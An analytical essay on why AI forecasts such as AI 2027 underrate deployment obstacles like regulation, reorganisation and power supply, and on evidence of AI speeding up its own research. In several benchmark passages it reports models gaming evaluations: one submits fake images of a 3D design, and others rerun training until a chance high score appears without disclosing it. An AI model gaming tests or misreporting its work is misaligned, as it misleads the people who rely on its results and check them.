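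The best evidence would come from following the 120 stalled projects. If 100 of them opened on their original sites within a few months of the planned date, opposition would appear to have had little effect. If 100 opened in other counties or states, opposition would mainly have moved construction. If most never opened anywhere and no other projects replaced them, opposition would have reduced the total amount built.

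Researchers would also have to rule out other causes. A shortage of money or electrical equipment could reduce the number of data centers that open in 2028 even if nobody objected to them. It would help to compare counties that passed moratoriums with similar counties that did not, as long as researchers also checked whether projects had moved from one group to the other.

Public opposition is probably already delaying some data centers and pushing others to new locations. But even a serious shortage of data centers would hardly affect light users of AI, such as the hypothetical insurer.

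## Why did forecasters leave the obstacles out?

Most of the famous forecasts mention the obstacles, but few estimate how much delay they would cause. Chips and electricity are the main exception, because AI companies plan for both and forecasters could quantify them. Part of the neglect was a mistake, but part was deliberate, because some forecasters were writing about research inside AI companies, where obstacles such as a hospital's approval process matter little.

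### What three forecasts assume about deployment

An obstacle matters to a forecast only if removing it would change a date or quantity it predicts. The table applies this test to *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the mass-unemployment scenario better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis".

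| Obstacle | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* | CitriniResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganising firms | Mentioned, no delay | Mentioned, expected to fade | About six months, for one budget cycle |
| Law and liability | Mentioned, then waived | Mentioned, no number | Absent from the account of adoption |
| Chips and power | Given numbers | Given numbers | Mentioned, no delay |
| Public opposition | Mentioned, little effect | Mentioned, no number | No effect on adoption |

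The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes plenty of hostility to AI. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington. By July 2027, disapproval of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, exceeds approval by 28 percentage points. That is not far from real public opinion. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, negative views of AI led positive ones by 21 points. But nobody in the scenario refuses OpenBrain a building permit. Rival companies call for rules to slow it down, and they are too late because the president already supports it.

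The government has more influence later in the story. In October 2027 a leaked memo leads officials to join a committee that oversees OpenBrain, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee slows the work, but only for months. In the other, AI systems advise the government so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced at work, and robot factories are built in special zones without the usual red tape. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked in a newsletter on "the almost total absence of governments" from the invention of the technology. A reader quoted the newsletter in the LessWrong comments on Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario.

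Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues and uses the same software. He accepted that firms must do a lot of tedious work to benefit from weaker models, but he expected the drop-in worker to require far less, since firms already know how to take on staff. Better agents might arrive before firms had finished adapting to the weaker models, so the economic effect could come as a sudden jump.

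That is a serious argument about reorganisation, but it doesn't cover law or liability. A human employee can hold a licence and take responsibility for a report. Aschenbrenner wrote that regulation might require doctors and lawyers to be human, and that people might resist the spread of robot factories. He thought growth could reach 30% a year or more where such barriers came down, but he didn't estimate how much they would slow it.

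CitriniResearch wrote its scenario as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Firms lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so other firms struggle and cut jobs too, in a loop with "no natural brake". Established companies often resist new technology, but in this scenario their shares have fallen so far that they have to adopt AI.

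The scenario includes one realistic delay. Companies had set their 2026 software budgets in late 2025, before they knew what the new agents could do, so many decisions waited for the mid-year review. But the shortage of power causes no delay. One manufacturer's gas turbines are sold out until 2040, which the scenario treats as good news for investors, and the data centers keep running and expanding. The shortage would matter somewhat less because consumers' agents can run on small models on phones and laptops.

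### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities answered within days. "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption", it wrote, meaning that AI could speed up its own improvement without firms adopting it any faster. It argued that daily use of AI at work should have been rising sharply if mass displacement of workers were close, but survey data showed that use was fairly stable. It also argued that scarce computing power would limit automation.

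The two sides also disagree about demand. CitriniResearch describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Citadel Securities replies that this breaks the rules of accounting, because if measured output rises, consumers, firms, the government or foreigners must be buying it.

In the scenario's example, a company that used to spend $100m a year on staff and $5m on AI now spends $70m and $20m. The staff lose $30m, the AI suppliers gain $15m and the company's owners keep the other $15m, so total income is unchanged. But suppose the staff would have spent 90% of the $30m, while the suppliers and owners spend or invest only 60% of it straight away. Spending from that $30m then falls from $27m to $18m. The accounting argument rules out output that nobody buys, but not a recession. Citadel Securities itself accepts that people spend less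 out of profits than out of wages, and its case relies partly on governments making up the difference.

Its reply lists regulation, organisational change, liability and lack of trust as limits on adoption, but estimates no delay for any of them, a weakness the scenario shares. It expects adoption to follow an S-curve, but that curve could take firms five years or fifty. The 2026 job figures show little disruption, but they don't settle the dispute because the scenario places the worst damage in 2027 and 2028.

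### From test scores to jobs

Forecasters often extend a trend in test results and then treat it as a trend in the economy. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, a model from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He extended that trend and projected AI that could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. GPT-4 had also passed a bar exam, but as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out at the time, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Examiners test what people find difficult and assume many skills that people find easy, such as noticing that a client is avoiding a subject.

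Programmers raised a similar objection in the comments on Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. One argued that most software work depends on knowing a company's existing code and business, while demonstrations of AI agents tended to involve small projects that needed little background. One of the scenario's writers agreed that the team might have set AI's starting level in programming too high. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* disputes the scenario's inference from a high score on a programming test to practical usefulness, and from practical usefulness to much faster research.

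These objections now look weaker for programming, where AI has improved quickly, but they still apply to work without clear instructions and automatic tests.

Another common mistake is to treat every job exposed to AI as a job lost. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. They counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. If those tasks took up a tenth of a 40-hour week, halving that time would save two hours. Only about 19% of workers had half or more of their tasks exposed, and even they might keep their jobs if demand for their work grew.

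CitriniResearch comes close to this mistake. It notes that office workers hold half of all American jobs and do about three-quarters of discretionary spending, and concludes that the jobs AI was taking "were the US economy". Those figures show how much damage mass layoffs could do, but not how many office workers AI would replace.

### How much does the remaining work matter?

Suppose a car insurance claim takes ten hours of staff time, and AI can do eight of those hours' work ten times as fast. The eight hours shrink to 0.8 hours, but a person still needs two hours for the rest. The claim now takes 2.8 hours, so the process is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the claim would still take two hours, so the process could be at most five times as fast.

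In 2026, Amodei used Amdahl's law to explain why jobs might survive. Under this law, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job gets done 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, that is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
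| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI does 80% of the work quickly, making it even faster saves little time compared with expanding the range of tasks it can do. Someone who forecasts from AI's speed alone will therefore overestimate how much AI speeds up the work as long as people still do the other 20%.

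The gain can also be much smaller than in the table. If staff spend an hour checking AI's work on each claim, the total rises from 2.8 hours to 3.8, and the process is only 2.6 times as fast as before. Waiting matters even more for the customer. A claim might take 30 days, with 28 spent waiting for a garage and a police report and two on the insurer's work. If AI makes the insurer's work 3.6 times as fast, the customer still waits more than 28 days.

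Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones of Stanford University has used the idea of "weak links", essential tasks that limit what the rest of the economy can produce. In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy that keeps automating tasks but still needs the ones it hasn't automated. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. If programming accounts for 2% of all costs, making it free saves only about 2% at first, although cheaper software may later lead to new products.

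Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Those economists warn that industries that use little AI could hold back overall productivity growth.

AI could still have large effects despite weak links. A firm may drop the slow step altogether, as when an insurer accepts photographs of a damaged car instead of sending an inspector. Electrified factories made their largest gains through that kind of redesign. The table also shows that the largest gains come when AI does nearly all of the work. If AI is 100 times faster than people, raising its share of the work from 50% to 80% increases the overall speed from 2 to 4.8 times, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the speed from about 17 to 50 times. A forecaster who saw years of modest gains and expected them to continue could be badly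 wrong.

### Does competition overcome resistance?

Many fast forecasts assume that rivalry will overcome obstacles. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, applies this argument to governments. He supposes that China is also close to superintelligence, and that an economy automating at full speed grows by 50% a year while a hesitant one grows by 25%. If the two economies started equal, the first would be about 1.7 times the size of the second after three years. Alexander calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide".

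Some politicians do reason like this. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the exchange as evidence that the scenario made readers think more about beating China than about safety.

But national rivalry puts little pressure on many of the people who cause delay. County boards worry about water and electricity bills, and malpractice insurers worry about claims. New York's governor paused permits for large data centers in July 2026 despite the rivalry with China. Aschenbrenner made a more careful version of the argument, suggesting that competition might force countries to remove the barriers to military production, which leaves room for slower change elsewhere.

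Competition between companies has mixed effects too. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former head of India's central bank, argues that established companies can keep customers while using older technology, because their systems make their service reliable. A new insurer with excellent software still has to persuade people that it will pay their claims. Competition can also cause setbacks, since a company that expands too soon and has a serious accident may lose its permits.

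Rajan's historical example is the telephone operator. Automatic exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last American operator wasn't replaced until the 1980s. That delay measures how long the last jobs survived. Most calls were going through without an operator decades before the 1980s, so the example doesn't show that most operators' jobs were safe for sixty years.

### When readers take a scenario for a forecast

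A detailed story can make events seem to come sooner than its writers expect. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each continuing from the last, until they reached an ending, and then started again from the beginning. They called the result their best guess, but its dates may be unlikely even if each step is likely.

A writer can include every step of a process and still leave out the delay by assuming the likelier outcome for each step. Suppose a company has to complete five steps before it can use AI widely, and each has a 75% chance of taking three months and a 25% chance of taking a year. The writer would describe a process that takes 15 months, but the chance that all five steps go smoothly is only 24%. The most likely total is 24 months, because exactly one delay is more likely than none, and the average is just over 26 months.

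Readers can make the error worse by ignoring warnings. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode rather than their median. CitriniResearch put "a scenario, not a prediction" near the top of its essay and said it wanted to explore a neglected risk.

Investors seem to have reacted anyway. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the market's fall that week may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, also called the essay fiction. But an investor didn't need to believe the story to sell. Someone who raised their estimate of the chance of such a crisis from 1% to 3% would have a good reason to own fewer shares in the companies most at risk.

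Rajan's article for Chicago Booth calls the scenario a "forecast" and says that in it AI ends most office employment by 2028. This greatly overstates the scenario, which describes a severe recession with 10.2% unemployment. Half of all workers in the country have office jobs, so if most of those jobs disappeared, unemployment would probably be higher than that, even with many laid-off workers finding worse-paid work, as they do in the scenario.

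### Did forecasters know too little about other industries?

Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and AI technology. The five writers' biographies mention AI research, policy, forecasting and blogging, but no experience of running a hospital or insurer. A team with this background could plausibly produce good estimates of computing power but write only a sentence or two about purchasing rules.

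Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists similarly came from knowing a great deal about neural networks and much less about the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

But a lack of industry knowledge can't fully explain why forecasters left the obstacles out. Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group they surveyed, such as economists or AI company employees, than between the groups. Car company executives knew their industry and still made promises about driverless cars that proved wrong. They needed to raise money and keep up with rivals, as the heads of AI companies do now.

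### The researchers who counted the obstacles

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on delay. They distinguish three stages: the invention of a method, the development of applications that use it, and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* illustrates the first stage with the discovery of electromagnetism and the choice between alternating and direct current. Applications such as lamps and motors came next, and factory owners then took about forty years to rebuild their factories around the motor.

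Each stage, from developing a method to deploying it, has its own limits, so a better method doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount. A model might improve tenfold on a test in a year while an insurer's lawyers take just as long to approve it. Test scores mostly measure progress in the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the large economic effects to take decades, a loose estimate that relies heavily on comparisons with earlier technologies. AI as Normal Technology also accepts that AI might break the pattern if it begins to improve itself, and takes that possibility seriously without treating it as a reason for alarm.

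In November 2026 they restated their position with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much office work is open-ended, so this gap makes it harder to attribute slow adoption to organisations alone. If AI closes the gap and firms still take decades to change, the evidence that organisations cause the delay will be much stronger.

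Karger and colleagues instead asked people for numbers. They described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked how likely each was and what the economy would look like if it happened.

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
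- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Most economists expected modest growth even though they didn't expect AI to stall. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined. Yet the typical respondent forecast growth of 2.5% a year, only somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists cited adoption lags, ageing populations, government policy, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies as reasons growth wouldn't be much higher. Their answers combine all of these in one growth rate, so we can't tell, for example, how many years of delay they expected from regulation.

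The survey also shows why forecasts differ. For example, two hypothetical economists, Anna and Ben, agree that the economy will grow by 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. Anna puts the chance of rapid progress at 40% and thinks it would raise growth to 3%. Ben puts the chance at 60% and thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 7%. Anna's overall forecast is 2.4% (40% of 3 plus 60% of 2), and Ben's is 5%.

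If Ben adopted Anna's view of how likely rapid progress is, his forecast would fall to 4%, still far above hers. If he instead adopted her view of how rapid progress would affect growth, it would fall to 2.6%, and they would almost agree. A variance decomposition splits up a whole group's disagreement in the same way. Karger and colleagues' decomposition shows that experts, like Anna and Ben, mostly disagree more about AI's effects than about its timing.

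A breakthrough in AI might therefore do little to settle the argument about jobs. Anna and Ben could watch the same model pass every test and still expect very different economies. Evidence about how firms use the model, how much they reorganise and which tasks remain would do more to narrow their disagreement.

### Leaving obstacles out on purpose

*AI 2027* has a good defence for part of its scenario. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes obstacles to improving AI, such as limited computing power, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously may expect AI to improve a little, automate a few more chip factories, and use the extra chips to improve again, in a slow cycle that could take decades.

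In *AI 2027*, most of the improvement in AI happens inside an AI company's own data centers. AI systems find more efficient ways to use the chips they have, and the company releases few new models because it would rather use its computing power for research. By the time the AI is superintelligent, the world outside the data centers has hardly changed. If AI research can advance that far without wide deployment, obstacles to deployment, such as a hospital's slow purchasing process, couldn't delay it.

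The writers also looked for obstacles to AI research itself. They asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most expected to work somewhat faster. Their answers are weak evidence for a very large speed-up, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. But the question shows that the team was asking about the obstacles that mattered most to its main claim.

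The defence doesn't cover the later part of the scenario, in which superintelligent AI rebuilds the economy within about a year. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this with Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the US government during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. In the scenario, superintelligent AI has plenty of money and political support, and plans better than the officials of the 1940s. Alexander admits he is sceptical of such fast automation.

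Willow Run shows that governments can remove obstacles quickly when they want to. But the United States was at war, and Ford was building a product the government had already promised to buy. Many more people would oppose replacing millions of office workers in peacetime.

CitriniResearch can't use the same defence, because its essay is about the wider economy, and mass unemployment depends on thousands of employers changing how they work. The essay assumes that they all do so quickly. That assumption is reasonable given the essay's stated purpose of exploring a risk that investors had neglected, but the purpose isn't evidence that employers would change that fast.

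### Counting obstacles but underrating AI

Some careful economic estimates have the opposite weakness. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14% on those tasks, productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

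Acemoglu separated what AI could do from what firms would pay for and gave each step a number, which the makers of dramatic forecasts often don't do. But his figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate came from research on computer vision, and the cost of AI has fallen very fast since then. If 40% of tasks were exposed and firms could profitably automate 80% of those, the same method would give a gain of 4.6%, about seven times his estimate. Karger and colleagues cite another estimate, by Aghion and Bunel, of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which also depends heavily on how many tasks firms can profitably automate.

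The survey's forecasts for rapid progress may be too cautious as well. Experts expected the share of adults working or seeking work to fall by 2050, but they attributed only about half of that fall to AI. That half would be around 10 million jobs, or one worker in 18, some twenty years after AI had surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. New kinds of work could make up for many of the losses. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But AI that surpasses people at most tasks could probably do many of the new jobs too, so past job creation is weaker evidence here than usual.

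Someone in 2024 could have correctly predicted little unemployment in 2026 by wrongly assuming that AI would remain mediocre. That success is a poor reason to trust their forecast for 2030. If obstacles have been holding back a capable technology, its effects could grow as firms work through them, even if the models don't improve further.

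## Would more capable AI remove the obstacles?

More capable AI would probably do much of the work that delays deployment, such as connecting new software to old databases. It would help much less with licences, long trials and power supplies, and it could worsen chip shortages and public hostility. Automated AI research and loss of control could happen before most of these obstacles matter.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse for weak AI?

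In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says he thinks AI has had little economic effect outside programming because it isn't good enough. He calls diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse. Borrowing a comparison from the writer Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, so AI that was truly like a person should too.

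Patel expects more capable AI to be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read all of the company's messages and files within minutes. Hiring people is also risky because weak candidates can look like strong ones, but a company could copy an AI worker it had already tested.

He thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who had to judge whether dots on microscope slides were a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that engineers could easily train a model to do that. But another lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task will be different too. Nobody would pay to train a model for each of these small judgements, which people learn to make as they work.

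Patel also pointed to the gap between AI companies' revenue and office workers' pay, which totals tens of trillions of dollars a year. He put the gap at four orders of magnitude, but it was nearer three, since the leading AI companies were earning about $30bn a year at the time. He expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $100bn between them by July 2026.

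In February 2026 he put the argument to Dario Amodei in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer at a large company can install it as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it and their managers have to decide how to introduce it to, say, 3,000 developers.

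This is a good example because both kinds of company can buy the same model on the same day, so a difference in capability can't explain the delay. But Amodei was describing his own company's customers from memory, and the delay lasted months rather than decades.

Amodei's spending plans also suggest he takes the lag seriously. He guessed that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, but thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or even five. He therefore refused to commit Anthropic to $1 trillion a year of computing power from the end of 2027. He said the company would go bankrupt if revenue came to only $800bn.

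He also conceded part of Patel's case, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough at using a computer and that this was holding back deployment. Patel's own business, which presumably has no compliance department or procurement rules to slow it down, is further evidence that AI's limitations hold back its use. Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and he still hires people. The AI does "a seven-out-of-ten job" and doesn't get better with feedback as an employee would.

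The comparison with immigrants works less well for legal barriers. Even highly skilled foreign surgeons can't immediately start operating in American hospitals. Most have to pass exams and repeat years of training first. Immigrants also usually fill existing posts, whereas an insurer that replaces a department with software has to decide which posts to abolish and who is responsible for mistakes, even if the software is excellent.

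### Tests without the obstacles

Testing AI on real jobs, without an organisation to slow it down, is one way to tell whether weak AI or slow organisations are limiting deployment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with paid freelance projects. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026), the test uses 240 projects from Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

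The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, although US export controls cut its test short after 218 projects. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

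Patel was therefore right about this kind of work at the time he wrote. AI failed on more than 97% of the projects, and the failures were not caused by legal obstacles or budget cycles.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of using AI. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the July test capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If a client always tried AI first and spent the full $150, each project where the AI failed would cost $750, including $600 to hire a freelancer.

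| AI's success rate | Cost of the AI attempt | Average cost of freelancers | Total per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 16.1% | $150 | $503 | $653 |
| 41.3% | $150 | $352 | $502 |

On these assumptions, trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The best model may have passed that rate between July and November 2026. If so, deployment lag for this work began only recently, and we can't infer much from the small effects so far about how long it will last. However, the actual spending may have been lower than $150, and AI probably does better on the cheaper projects.

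An extra $100 of checking on each project would also wipe out the saving. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, which reviewers could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. Using AI to check the work didn't go well either, because AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) measured reliability more directly. It used 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that an AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Mistakes in seeing what was in an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

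Errors add up over a long job. If a task needs ten judgements in a row and AI gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all ten right only 74% of the time. The exam's questions are unusually hard for models, so ordinary work should go better. But an employer who can't predict which answers will be wrong has to check them all.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a further test in November met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A small research group that studies AI has few reasons to resist using it, so these results also suggest that the models lack the necessary capability.

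AI models are showing signs of progress on learning from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game, though this is still far short of learning from six months in a job.

The tests support Patel's explanation for 2025 and a mixture of the two explanations for late 2026. Freelance work will be a useful further test, because reorganisation isn't an obstacle there. If limited capability was the main obstacle, AI should take over many more freelance projects during 2027. If large companies then lag far behind individual clients on similar work, deployment lag will explain most of the difference.

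### Could AI do the integration work itself?

AI is getting better at much of the work that delays companies. In 2026 engineers used AI to rewrite some very large programs, a job that companies often put off for years. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into a different programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code.

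GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At $250,000 a year each, eight programmers would have cost $3m over 18 months.

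Speed like this would help the invented insurer with 600 claims handlers. The software company needed six months to build its product, and engineers later needed nine months to connect it to the insurer's systems. If AI cut each step to one month and nothing else changed, AI would settle its first real claim in month 11 instead of month 24, and half of all claims in month 29 instead of month 42. Both would happen 13 months sooner, which cuts the wait for first use by more than half but the wait for wide use by less than a third.

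AI is unusually well suited to rewriting programs, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can run both and compare the results. But some of an insurer's rules may be known only to its staff, and its software may exchange data with garages and banks that have their own systems. Amodei gave a smaller example of the same problem. A model can rewrite an old program that checks code before release, but someone at the company has to notice that the program is holding up work and ask for the change.

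Other obstacles remain mostly because someone has to give permission. AI can draft an application for a medical device in days, but it can't decide that Medicare will pay for a scan no doctor has read, approve a gas pipeline across state land, or change a dockworkers' contract that runs until 2030. Better performance might persuade the people who make those decisions, especially if human checking no longer improves the results. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, gives chess as a precedent. Teams of a person and a computer once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. If that happened in radiology, requiring a doctor's final read would raise costs without improving safety, and hospitals would have a stronger case for repealing the rule, though repeal would still require a political decision.

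Trust often depends on evidence that takes time to collect. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, better software wouldn't have made missed cancers show up any sooner. Rapid progress can add to this delay, because a company that replaces its model every few months may have a long safety record only for versions it no longer sells. A hospital or malpractice insurer then has to decide how much the old results apply to the new model.

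Physical construction is slower to change than software. AI could help engineers design a better electrical transformer or plan a factory, but workers still have to build them. Robots might eventually do that work, although companies would first have to make the robots.

### AI research needs no outside customers

*AI is Not Normal Technology* largely accepts that institutions change slowly. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". AI could be changing very quickly while most offices stay the same.

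The clearest way for more capable AI to remove the obstacles is by speeding up research inside AI companies, where deployment needs no sales contract or outside approval. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR investigated how much this helps. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings:

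- The comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and covers tasks with clear instructions.
- METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.
- It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.
- AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

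The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

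The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly what METR's figures imply if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). This speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group's earlier gradings had found overall progress slower than in the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

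All the forecasters in the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

That last forecast is about capability, not deployment. The forecasters also name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change, so their forecasts share its uncertainty. If the true speed-up were 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

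Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks forecasters should have been less surprised, because AI companies had been saying much the same thing. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He highlights that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too.

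### Why the evidence on automated research conflicts

A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method or had access to the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and had to think of ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.

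On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and neither report made this clear. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it fully.

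Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar result on 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and access to powerful chips, but all five models fell below the target.

These results are compatible with METR's. Epoch AI tested AI working alone, whereas METR studied researchers working with AI, and METR agrees that AI can't yet do the most important work by itself. The models in Epoch AI's test pursued bad ideas and missed suspicious results, which Anthropic's staff can catch. The staff also have stronger unreleased models. Epoch AI has published results for only one research problem, which may have been unusually hard.

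The disagreement matters more for 2027. A superhuman AI researcher would have to work without the people who now catch these mistakes. METR's data can't show how close AI is to doing that, because a company could double its speed with AI assistants that never learn to work alone. But scores have been rising fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

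### What automated research still needs

AI companies can avoid the obstacles their customers face, but they still need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which an AI company makes progress through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods in the model must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

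Finding better methods takes researchers' time and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, which means that speeding up researchers while the supply of chips stays the same has a limited effect:

speed of finding better methods = √(researchers' speed × chips for experiments)

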